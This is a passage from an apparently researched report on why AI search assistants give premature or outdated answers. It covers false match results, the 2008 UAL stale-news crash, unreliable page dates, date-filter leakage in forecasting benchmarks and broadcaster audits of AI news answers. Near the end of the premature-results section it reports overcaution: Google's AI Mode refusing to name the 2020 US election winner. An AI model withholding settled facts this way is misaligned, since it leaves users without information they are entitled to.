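Several later cases resemble these three. On 20 December 2025, hours before the Philadelphia Eagles played the Washington Commanders, a post in the Google app announced that the Eagles had won 27–17 and clinched their division. The post linked to an accurate preview by a local television station, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google app hiccup jumps the gun before the Eagles-Commanders game* (2025). According to the preview, the Eagles could become the first team since 2004 to win that division twice in a row. The division claim may have come from that sentence with "could" removed, but an accurate preview would not have contained a final score or the highlights the post described.

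A Google AI Overview had made a similar error that September, when it described the Baltimore Ravens' "most recent and notable game" against the Detroit Lions as a 31–27 win. Rodriguez (2025) pointed out in *Google AI Must have Stolen Biffs Sports Almanac* that the game was due to start a few hours later. The Overview had the correct date but treated the game as already played.

On 5 July 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sent users an AI-written alert that Norway had beaten Brazil 3–2 at the World Cup. The match had not started, and Coinbase's market page listed a weather delay. Norway later won 2–1. PYMNTS's *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn’t Started* (2026) reported that the alert came from a news feature in the company's prediction market app. Because users bet on outcomes in the app, OECD's *Coinbase AI System Sends False World Cup Result Notification* (2026)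 treats the false alert as a potential financial harm. Neither account identifies a source for the score.

PYMNTS contrasts the alert with forecasts from Opta, a sports data company, which before the quarter-finals gave France a 27.3% chance of winning the tournament. A percentage like this is safer for a retrieval system to extract because it still looks like a forecast when separated from the rest of the page.

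Google's Discover feed made the same kind of mistake about a product launch when it replaced an Ars Technica headline with "Steam Machine price revealed". Valve, the machine's maker, had not announced a price, as Futurism's *Google Discover Hates News* noted. The original headline, quoted by The Decoder, advised readers not to expect the machine "to be priced like" a console. Google described the rewritten headlines as a small experiment, according to Android Authority.

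Election results arrive gradually, which leaves more time for a chatbot to name a winner too early. On the evening of the US election in November 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok told TechCrunch that Donald Trump had won Ohio while officials were still counting votes. Inside Telecom's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation* suggests that Grok may have relied on data from earlier elections, but this is a guess.

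Tests of chatbots before the 2026 midterms found errors about voting rather than winners announced early. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 6% of responses to general questions in English were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

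### The gap before a result page exists

Before a major contest, many web pages discuss who will win. Until a search system has indexed the first report of the result, a search for the winner still returns pages, even though none of them can accurately report who won.

On the morning of Malinin's free skate, the best search matches were probably previews, reports of his lead and reports of the team event. Many would have had his name near the word "gold". A preview might give the day of the final without saying it was still to come, since its readers would know. The model would have to infer this by comparing the date of the event with the current date.

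The wording of the question can make the error more likely. "Who won gold?" presupposes that somebody has won, and a model that accepts this only has to find a name. The presupposition can also affect the search. In HyDE, a model writes a hypothetical answer and uses it to search, so it might write "Malinin won gold" and retrieve a report of the team event. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has published the searches behind the Malinin answers.

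A question that presupposes a winner does not always lead to a mistake. ChatGPT and Google AI Mode answered the same question by saying that the event was unfinished. The agency did not report comparing it with a neutral question, such as "Has the men's free skate finished?", so its test cannot show how much the wording mattered. The Eagles and Coinbase errors appeared in posts and alerts that did not depend on a user asking who had won.

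Some pages name a winner before the contest takes place. In *YouTube ran highlights for Club World Cup games before they were played*, Mantzarlis (2025) found that the top result in Google's video search for Juventus against Manchester City in June 2025 was a highlights video of a 3–2 match that the teams had not yet played. The video had more than 700,000 views. It showed Manchester City's coach in a puffer jacket, although the match was to be played in Florida in June.

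Pages of this kind also appeared about the 2026 Academy Awards. *Oscars 2026 Best Picture Upset* (2026), dated 9 March, reports that a film called "Silicon Mirage" won Best Picture the night before. *Inside the 98th Academy Awards Best Picture Controversy* (2026), on the same site and dated a day earlier, names "The Last Horizon" as the winner. The ceremony took place on 15 March, and "One Battle After Another" won, according to Fortune (2026). No AI answer is known to have repeated either invented winner. A system that compared the pages' dates with the date of the ceremony could have rejected both.

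### What a correct answer would have said

On the morning of 13 February, a correct answer about the skating would have been: "Nobody has won yet. The men's free skate is later today. Malinin leads after the short program, and the gold medal he won on 8 February was in the team event." This corrects the false assumption in the question and explains why a user might already have seen Malinin described as a gold medallist. Google AI Mode gave the most important part, that the final part of the competition was still to come. For the Super Bowl, the chatbot only had to give the odds and say that the game was later that day.

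To give such an answer, the model needs the event date and the current date. It does not have to decide whether each page is a forecast, an ability researchers have tested separately. If the event has not happened yet, no page can genuinely report its result. Once the scheduled time has passed, the system needs to search again, because the contest may have finished, run late or been postponed.

Too much caution produces the opposite error, in which an AI withholds a settled result. In October 2026, Google's AI Mode named the winner of the 2016 US presidential election but referred users who asked about the 2020 election to the Federal Election Commission, almost six years after Joe Biden won it. Bickerton (2026) reports in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that Google blamed a "technology gap".

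## An old bankruptcy story taken for new in 2008, and how a page gets its date

To reject a match report published before the match, a system needs the report's publication date. The date of a web page is often hard to establish, and a wrong one can make an old event look new. In September 2008, Google News listed a six-year-old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy as current, and shares in the airline's parent company, UAL, fell by as much as 76% within minutes. No language model was involved, but an AI assistant could make the same mistake today because it relies on the same kinds of date.

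### From a newspaper archive to the stock market

The Chicago Tribune reported UAL's bankruptcy on 10 December 2002. The paper's owner, the Tribune Company, also published Florida's Sun-Sentinel, whose online archive included the story. UAL left bankruptcy in February 2006, but the story stayed online.

At about one in the morning on Sunday 7 September 2008, somebody opened the old bankruptcy story. So few people were using the site that this single visit put the story in the business page's "Popular Stories Business: Most Viewed" box, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Single Web Hit Led to UAL Glitch, Tribune Says*. The box apparently ranked stories by visits, regardless of age.

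Google's crawler fetched the Sun-Sentinel's business page at 01:17 Florida time, when the page had no link to the story. The crawler returned at 01:36, found the link and fetched the story 19 seconds later. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives these times from Google's records. The story had no dateline, the opening line in which newspapers give the place and date. The top of the page showed "September 7, 2008", presumably because the site printed the current date on every page. Google News indexed the story as new, and the first reader came to it from Google News three minutes later.

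Google displayed the story's date as 6 September, according to *Tribune Findings on United Airlines Story From December 2002* (2008), a press release that a user called BoredwLife copied to an airline pilots' forum. It was still 6 September in California when the crawler fetched the story, so Google seems to have displayed the date of its crawl, in Pacific time, rather than the date on the page. This fits Cohen's statement that the index stored the story under the date of the crawl.

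On Monday morning, a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter about the bonds of troubled companies, ran a routine search for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the story. The newsletter's publisher told the Los Angeles Times that the reporter had trusted it because of the date and because the same page had an item about Hurricane Ike, then in the news. The reporter posted a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals most financial firms use and which carried items from the newsletter. *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the resulting headline: "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs."

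Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed the day from press reports.

| New York time, 8 September | What happened | UAL share price |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Previous close, on Friday | $12.30 |
| 10:53 | Reporter sends Bloomberg a summary and a link | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | Price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | Lowest point | $3.00 |
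| 11:03 | Headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq, the stock exchange, halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The price had already recovered to about $8 before United's denial appeared, so some traders had probably opened the link and read the story, which gave United's share price as 97 cents and had readers' comments from 2002. At the lowest point, UAL had lost about $1.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq let the trades stand, so investors who had sold at $3 were left with their losses.

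The companies blamed each other. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), United accused the Sun-Sentinel of posting the old article "with the date changed". Two months later, the Columbia Journalism Review also wrote that the newspaper had republished it without the original date. Tribune denied this in a press release, saying that only a link had appeared, that the story's address had not changed and that Google's crawler had fetched the story many times before, most recently the previous week.

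Cohen wrote that Google News first crawled the story that night. Both companies could be right if Google's general search index already contained the page but Google News did not, though neither offered that explanation. If Tribune was right about the earlier crawls, Google had evidence in its own records that the page was not new.

### The share price after the correction

Correcting the story did not immediately restore the price. To estimate how long the effect lasted, Carvalho and colleagues modelled what UAL's shares would have done without the false report:

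r(UAL) − r(f) = c + β₁[r(M) − r(f)] + β₂[r(A) − r(f)] + β₃[r(O) − r(f)] + e

Here r(UAL) is the return on UAL's shares over 15 minutes and r(f) is the return on a risk-free investment. The other returns are for the US stock market (M), an index of airline shares (A) and crude oil (O). The constant c and the three β values come from fitting the model to data from March 2008 to the last trading day before the false report, and e is what the model does not explain. The economists then entered the actual returns for the following days to calculate the price UAL's shares would probably have had without the report.

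Over the remaining four trading days of that week, the real price averaged 19% below the calculated one. On 16 September, the seventh trading day counting the day of the error, the gap averaged only 1.6%.

The delay is hard to explain, since by Tuesday the press had widely reported the mistake. The economists found little evidence that it came from the shares becoming harder to trade, investors growing wary of news about the company, or the banking crisis affecting United through its dealings with JPMorgan Chase. The model explains only about 40% of the variation in UAL's returns, so some unrelated bad news could have contributed, especially in the week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. But an unrelated problem at United is a less likely explanation, because shares in four other large US airlines fell by 26% to 32% at about the same time and also took days to recover.

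### The signals that date a page

Google still has to estimate when pages appeared. Next to some search results it shows a byline date, which it defines as its estimate of when the page "was updated or published". A reader can't tell which of the two the date refers to. *Influence your byline dates in Google Search*, Google's guide for site owners, explains that Google combines several signals because each can be wrong, but it doesn't explain how Google weighs them.

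Seven signals are commonly available, though few pages have all of them.

| Signal | Who sets it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible date on the page | The publisher's staff or page template | Publication or the latest update |
| datePublished and dateModified in the page's code | The publishing software | First publication and latest change |
| lastmod in the site's sitemap | The publishing software | The last significant change |
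| HTTP Last-Modified | The web server | The last change to the file it sends |
| Date in the web address | The publishing software, when it creates the page | Usually first publication |
| First crawl | The search engine | When its crawler first found the page |
| Dates in the text | The writer | Whatever the sentence is about |

**The visible date** can be missing or unlabelled. Google advises publishers to label it "Published" or "Last updated". A template that prints the current date at the top of every page, as the Sun-Sentinel's seems to have done, can make any archived article look new.

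**datePublished and dateModified** are fields in schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing pages to software. They separate the publication and modification dates that Google's byline date combines. In Google's example, a page was published at 08:00 on 20 July 2021 and modified at 09:20. Google (2019) warned that publishers sometimes leave these fields out or use the wrong time zone. A difference of a few hours can change the date. When Google's crawler fetched the United story, it was 6 September in California and 7 September in Florida. Google News therefore also requires a visible date and time.

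Even a correct publication date would not have identified RFI's draft obituaries, because the drafts really did first appear on 16 November 2020.

**The sitemap** is a list of a site's pages for crawlers. Google uses its lastmod dates to decide when to recrawl known pages. According to Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023), publishers should update lastmod when they change the main text, the structured data or the links, but not for a trivial change to a sidebar or footer. If a publisher keeps listing a page as changed yesterday when it last changed seven years ago, Google eventually stops trusting the site's dates. Search Engine Journal reports that Gary Illyes, who works on Google Search, said this trust is all or nothing.

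Some publishing software sets every page's lastmod date to the current time, which makes the dates useless, as a Google employee explained in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap*. The article also reports figures from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which found sitemaps on 58% of hosts and lastmod dates in 84% of those sitemaps. Bing judged 79% to have correct values and 18% incorrect ones, while 3% had dates for only some pages. If the last three percentages refer to the sitemaps with lastmod dates, about 38% of all hosts supply correct dates throughout.

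**HTTP Last-Modified** is a line that a web server can send with a page, mainly so that browsers and crawlers can avoid downloading the same file twice. For a stored file, it usually gives the time the file last changed on the server, so moving a site to a new machine can reset it. Many servers build each page on request, and they may send the current time or leave the line out. Google's guide to byline dates does not mention Last-Modified.

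A date in the web address is harder to change by accident, because a new address breaks existing links. But the text can change while the address stays the same. A number in an address may also refer to something other than the publication date. For example, the "2020" in "election2020", part of the address of a page about US presidential candidates, is the year of the election.

The date of the first crawl is the only one of the seven signals that the publisher doesn't control. It proves the page existed by that day, but the page may be much older. If a newspaper redesigns its site and gives every story a new address, for example, a crawler will find thousands of old stories that appear to be new pages.

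**Dates in the text** cause errors when software mistakes the date of an event for the date of the page. Google tells publishers not to use a future date or an event's date as the page's date, and to consider removing other dates if Google keeps choosing the wrong one.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected about 102,000 documents from four search services used by AI developers. Only 36.8% had a publication date, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day the researchers retrieved the document. Most of these impossible dates came from previews and score pages that had taken the date of an upcoming game. A preview dated this way could pass for a report written on the day of the game.

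### Dates refreshed without new content

Publishers have a reason to make pages look recent. An article in Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, says that someone who sees a three-year-old date on a page about email marketing tools will probably leave. It recommends regularly updating such pages and their modification dates. It also warns against "fake freshness", which means changing the date without meaningfully changing the text. The line between the two is vague, since a publisher can change one sentence and call the page updated.

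Google has tried to discourage sites from faking their dates. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017) reports that, according to Illyes, a site that does this can lose the dates shown beside its search results. The penalty removes the false date but does not supply the correct one.

A search engine can detect some false updates by comparing the page with an earlier copy. If only the date has changed, the new date is not evidence that the content is newer. Google's documentation, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, lists comparing a lastmod date with the page's actual last change as one way to verify it. An assistant that fetches a page only once has no earlier copy to compare it with.

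An honest update can also make outdated text look current. If an editor corrects a price in the second paragraph, the new date applies to the whole page, including an outdated sentence in the ninth. The page-age field in Claude's search results has this limitation. The new date can raise the page's position in systems that favour recent pages, and it may affect which of two conflicting pages the model relies on.

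### Pages from before a date that contain later information

Researchers who test AI forecasters have measured how unreliable page dates can be. Waiting for future events takes months, so they often ask a model about past events and limit its search to pages dated before the outcome. If the date limit fails, the model can read what happened instead of forecasting it.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, collected examples of such failures. One was a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. The search was limited to January to September of that year, but it returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize. They gave three reasons for these errors: publishers update pages without changing the date, sidebars and comments add current material to old articles, and search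 engines often can't determine when a page first appeared.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether search engines' date filters keep out later information. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and wrote 10 to 20 searches for each. Using Google's "before:" filter, they collected about 100 pages per question that were supposed to predate the question's opening. They repeated the test with DuckDuckGo's date filter, which returned usable results for 389 questions. They then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge whether each page contained later information and how much it revealed.

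| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages examined | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The figures for questions are high partly because one page among about 100 was enough to count a question. In the forecasting experiment, which used only questions with at least one revealing page, an average of 2.6 pages per question revealed the answer. An assistant that reads ten results would often miss them. The judging model matched human labels on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, although it was fairly reliable at recognising pages that gave the answer away.

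A few such pages were enough to change the forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, the model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, almost the same as with no pages. With pages that gave major clues or the answer, it scored 0.108.

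The pages leaked later information in four ways:

- The publisher had updated the page. A database of North Korean missile tests first appeared in 2017, and a search limited to before November 2021 returned it with launches up to 2023.
- A box of related articles gave the answer. The main text of one 2016 article contained nothing recent, but a link beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
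- The page's own date was wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- The page left something out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Google returned the CNN timeline for a search limited to before October 2021, although the page's address contains "2025/06". Checking the address for a date would have caught this page but not the missile database, whose address has only "1984-present".

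Older pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions opened in 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions opened in 2025.

Tao and colleagues ran a similar test and could compare its results with what the search services had returned while the questions were still open. They began saving results for questions from two prediction markets in September 2026. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated the same searches for 60 questions, with and without each service's date filter.

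| Search service | Results with later information, unfiltered | Filtered | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated, unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 42% | 18% | 87% | 60% |
| Exa | 31% | 27% | 90% | 92% |
| Serper, which returns Google results | 32% | 17% | 73% | 43% |
| Parallel | 37% | No suitable filter | 90% | No suitable filter |

The judging model flagged only 3% of the results saved from Tavily before the outcomes occurred, and the results appeared to state the outcome for 10% of questions. Most of these cases were false alarms or facts that were already public, such as a film that had already passed the review score in question. The much higher rates in the table therefore mostly reflect real leaks.

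The filters failed for different reasons. Exa removed every result it had dated after the limit but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. Serper still returned results dated after the limit, 12% of the total. Tavily gave no dates, so nobody outside the company could check how its filter worked. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports or culture, and sports sites often replace a preview with the final score at the same address, so the rates might be lower for other subjects.

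These replaced previews also make pre-written pages harder to detect. Suppose a sports site publishes a preview of Harwick against Estmere two days before the cup final, then replaces the text with the result after the match. If the page keeps its original date, it looks like a result written before the match. A system that rejected every page dated before the event it reports would discard this correct report. To distinguish it from a pre-written result, the system would need a copy saved before the match or a record of when the text changed.

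### Checking the text as well as the date

Because date filters are unreliable, some researchers avoid general search engines. *CruxBench* (2026) uses a news service that supplies publication times with its articles. Others keep the filter but also have a language model read each result and remove any that contain information from after the cutoff date.

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, measured the effect of the second check. They gave four models 300 past questions under three conditions. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 56 with search and both checks, and 72 with search and the date filter alone. Across the four models, removing the second check raised the score by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point range among all 27 model configurations in their main test. Some of that increase was legitimate, because the check also removed harmless material such as schedules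 of future events. The check kept only about 40% to 43% of the results. In a separate audit of 10,000 results that passed both checks, 1.37% still contained later facts.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, use the search engine's date filter only to narrow the candidate pages. Their software fetches each page and removes menus, advertisements and lists of related articles. A language model that has not seen the question then judges whether the remaining text was public before the date limit. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, including pages whose timing it could not establish, some of which were probably harmless. The software also replaces Wikipedia articles with the last version from before the limit, and hides the search engine's own titles, excerpts and dates from the forecasting model because the engine generates them during the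 search.

Using saved copies avoids having to judge each page. In a test reported in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a model forecast the answers to 150 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It did about as well as the market price when it used pages saved before the date limit. With only a date filter, its Brier score was 0.052 better than the market's, probably because it had read about the outcomes.

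Even saved pages can give clues about later events if a present-day search engine selects them. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. The pages may have been correctly dated, but later events had probably changed which ones Google ranked highly.

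These tests mostly concern pages that appear old but contain later facts. Tao and colleagues also recorded an error closer to the United case, in which a model mistook an old event for a current one. Claude Sonnet 5 was forecasting a September 2026 American football game between the Philadelphia Eagles and the Tennessee Titans when it found undated pages about a 2018 win and took them to be about the upcoming game. Three other models read the same pages correctly, and Claude no longer made the error after it received the next set of search results.

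## Assistants that name former office-holders: the broadcasters' audits of news answers

An assistant can give an outdated answer without relying on a misdated page. On 28 May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the pope was, and ChatGPT named Francis. Within two days, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had made the same mistake in answers to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, although Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death.

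All three answers come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, audited how AI products handle the news. Most false reports of deaths and premature announcements of winners come to light because somebody happens to notice them, so these cases don't reveal how often such errors occur. An audit puts a fixed set of questions to each product and grades the answers, so the errors can at least be counted.

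### The BBC's audit and the international one

The BBC ran its first audit in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reported that the BBC usually blocks these products from its website but lifted the block for the test. BBC journalists who knew the subjects graded 362 answers and found significant issues in 51% of them. Research Live reported in *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

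Two of the errors concerned British politicians. Tech.co's *Study* reports that ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister about five months after he had lost the job, and that Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister more than a year and a half after she had left. Neither Tech.co nor Research Live identifies the pages behind these answers. An old page may explain Copilot's error, because Tobitt reports that Copilot, when asked for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, relied solely on a BBC live page from 2022, when Sturgeon was still first minister.

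The international audit involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions and requested that they use its own material. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. They ranged from "Where is Elon Musk from?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

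Journalists at each broadcaster graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, which the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes as one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, three times the rate of ChatGPT, the next worst. Rates of accuracy issues were similar across the four assistants, ranging from 18% to 22%.

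The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results give a rough idea of the trend. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers in its sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. These figures may understate the improvement, because the first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones, which are probably worse. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the second round's questions further ahead, which left fewer about developing stories. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that assistants struggle with such stories, so easier questions may account for some of the improvement.

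Nobody appears to have repeated the full audit in 2026. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

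BBC Wales ran a smaller test before the Welsh parliamentary election of May 2026, with journalists posing as voters. According to CARE (2026), a British Christian charity, one chatbot described Rhun ap Iorwerth as leader of the party Plaid Cymru "until recently", although he still led it. This is the opposite of the error about the pope, since the chatbot treated a current leader as a former one.

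### What the assistants cited

For some of the outdated answers in the 2025 audit, the broadcasters recorded the source as well as the error.

| Assistant and broadcaster | Outdated answer | What it cited | Condition of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CBC (Canada) | NATO has 30 members and Sweden has not joined | A CBC story from 2023 | Stale |
| Copilot, BBC | A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | A BBC article from 2006 | Stale |
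| Copilot, NOS | Francis is pope | Dutch Wikipedia's article on Francis | Apparently current, but misread |
| Gemini, Radio France | Donald Trump might be re-elected | A White House page | Current, but misread or unused |
| ChatGPT, Yle | Francis is pope | A page on Yle's site and Wikipedia's article about Yle | Disputed |
| Gemini, NOS | Francis is pope | Nothing | No source |

Copilot's answer about NATO is the clearest example of an error caused by a stale page. The EBU's toolkit notes that Copilot cited the CBC story accurately. The story was out of date because Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. Copilot would have needed a newer page to correct the answer. The Oxford trial is an easier case because the article's age alone should have cast doubt on it. A vaccine trial under way in 2006 is very unlikely to still be under way in 2025.

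Copilot and Gemini both answered that Francis was pope, but they went wrong in different ways. Copilot cited the same Wikipedia article for this claim and for the date of his death. The article evidently reported the death, but Copilot did not infer that he was no longer pope. Gemini cited no page and advised the user to look for articles about Francis on the NOS website, so it probably answered from its training data.

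ChatGPT's answer is harder to classify because the two publications describe it differently. The EBU and BBC object that Wikipedia's article about Yle is irrelevant and does not mention Francis, while the EBU's toolkit describes the correct pope as available in the cited source. Both may be right, because ChatGPT also gave a second link, to a page on Yle's site. Its address looks like that of a topic page, which would list recent stories. ChatGPT did not take the answer from a stale page on either account.

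Two further errors began as forecasts. In one, from June 2025, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that two NASA astronauts stranded on the International Space Station "are expected to return to Earth in February" of that year, when they were already home. The sentence was probably a fair report of NASA's plans some months earlier.

The other forecast concerned that year's earthquake in Myanmar. When the broadcasters asked how many people had died, 47% of the answers had significant issues other than sourcing, the second-highest rate of any question. Several assistants mentioned an early US Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that this came from a forecasting model, which had given a 35% probability that the toll would fall in that range. Gemini's answer to RTVE included the figure of 10,000 without the probability.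 By the time of the audit, the estimate was more than two months old and actual counts were available.

For most of the former office-holders named, the source of the error is unknown. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general in answers to the German broadcaster DW, and Gemini named Paul Van Tigchelt as Belgium's justice minister. All three men had left those posts. Asked a month after the May 2025 election who had won Portugal's parliamentary elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result. The EBU and BBC do not identify the pages cited in these cases, and any of the names could have come from an outdated article or from the models' training data.

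The design of the audits may have made stale sources more common than in ordinary use. Asking an assistant to prefer one broadcaster narrows its search to that broadcaster's archive, where an article from 2006 can be among the closest matches. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies and removed their blocks only shortly before the test, so an index that had been blocked for months might have held few recent pages from those sites. Both effects are guesses, because nobody ran the same questions without asking the assistant to prefer a broadcaster.

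### Two studies of Google's AI Overviews

The broadcasters considered testing AI Overviews but left them out because Google often showed none for current news questions. Two studies have since examined AI Overviews using different methods.

Oumi, an AI start-up, analysed Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions with short answers. The Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. More than half of the correct answers in the later round were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not completely support them, according to the Miami Herald. TechSpot reports that this share rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds.

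*Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Google objected to the choice of benchmark. The objection is partly fair, because OpenAI, which created SimpleQA, mostly selected questions that its own earlier models had got wrong, so they are more obscure than a typical search. A more serious limitation for measuring stale answers is that OpenAI also required that the correct answers not change over time. This rules out questions such as "Who is the Pope?", so a product could score 100% on SimpleQA and still name Francis as the current Pope.

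The collection is also a poor basis for estimating errors across all Google searches. Chandler calculates that Google gives about 616 million wrong answers a day, assuming 5 trillion searches a year, an Overview on half of them and an error rate of 9%. In the second study, only 13.7% of searches returned an Overview. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 169 million, and that estimate still depends on SimpleQA's questions being typical.

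That study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), checked claims against their cited sources but did not test whether the claims were true. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

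| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages support the claim directly | 84.6% |
| They support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| They conflict with one another about it | 1.4% |
| They contradict it | 2.7% |
| They do not address it | 7.0% |

The last three groups make up 11.0% of the claims. This figure isn't directly comparable with Oumi's 56%, because Oumi counted whole answers, and an answer fails if any part of it lacks support. The Overviews in the study by Xu and colleagues contained about 13 claims each. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹³). The true share is probably lower because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers, but most of the apparent disagreement could come from counting claims in one study and whole answers in the other.

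### Unsupported claims and claims with a stale source

A claim can be true or false whether or not the cited page supports it, and the outdated answers include examples of all four combinations.

| | True on the day of the question | False on the day of the question |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited page supports the claim** | A correct answer that the reader can check | Copilot on NATO's 30 members |
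| **The cited page does not support it** | Oumi's correct but "ungrounded" answers | Gemini on Trump's possible re-election |

A claim is unsupported when the cited page does not back it up. The model may have added something from its training data, misread the page or attached the wrong link. A reader can discover the problem by opening the page, and a program can do so by comparing the page with the answer. These checks miss an outdated claim if a stale page supports it. A reader who follows the link will find a reputable broadcaster stating that NATO has 30 members, and may trust the answer more as a result.

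The remedies differ too. A model that kept strictly to its sources would make fewer unsupported claims, but it would still repeat any outdated information in them, so Copilot's answer about NATO would have been the same.

Most audits do not separately count claims supported by outdated pages, partly because identifying them takes more work. A grader needs only the answer and the cited page to check whether one supports the other. Recognising an outdated page also requires knowing what was true on the day of the question and whether the page was correct when written, which usually means finding other pages. Even without this step, journalists in the international audit reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

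The broadcasters' grading form also had no separate category for the error. For sourcing, graders judged whether the source supported the claims in the answer, and the source for Copilot's NATO answer did. The mistake would therefore fall under accuracy, together with invented facts, wrong numbers and altered quotations. The EBU's toolkit does list out-of-date information separately under accuracy, and under sourcing it separates out-of-date sources from sources that do not support the claim. But it is a catalogue of errors with examples and gives no counts for these types.

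Xu and colleagues used five verdicts, none of them for the age of a source. In one of their examples, an Overview gave 10:30 p.m. Eastern time as the expected end of the 2026 Academy Awards. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another put the show's usual length at about three and a half hours. They judged the claim to be supported in broader terms, which places it among the 89.0% of claims they treat as consistent with their sources. That verdict is reasonable because the ceremony runs to a similar schedule every year. If the claim had been about which film won Best Picture, relying on the previous year's page would have produced an error.

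Before the comparison, the software in that study also removed headers from the cited pages, and often the publication date with them, so the checking model may have been unable to detect that a page was old.

Timing can make the categories even harder to tell apart. Suppose an assistant copies an outdated name from a Wikipedia article, and an editor corrects the article before the auditor opens it. The auditor will then record that the source contradicts the answer, although the page supported it when the assistant answered. The auditor could avoid this error only with a copy of the page saved at the time of the answer.

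### How common stale answers are

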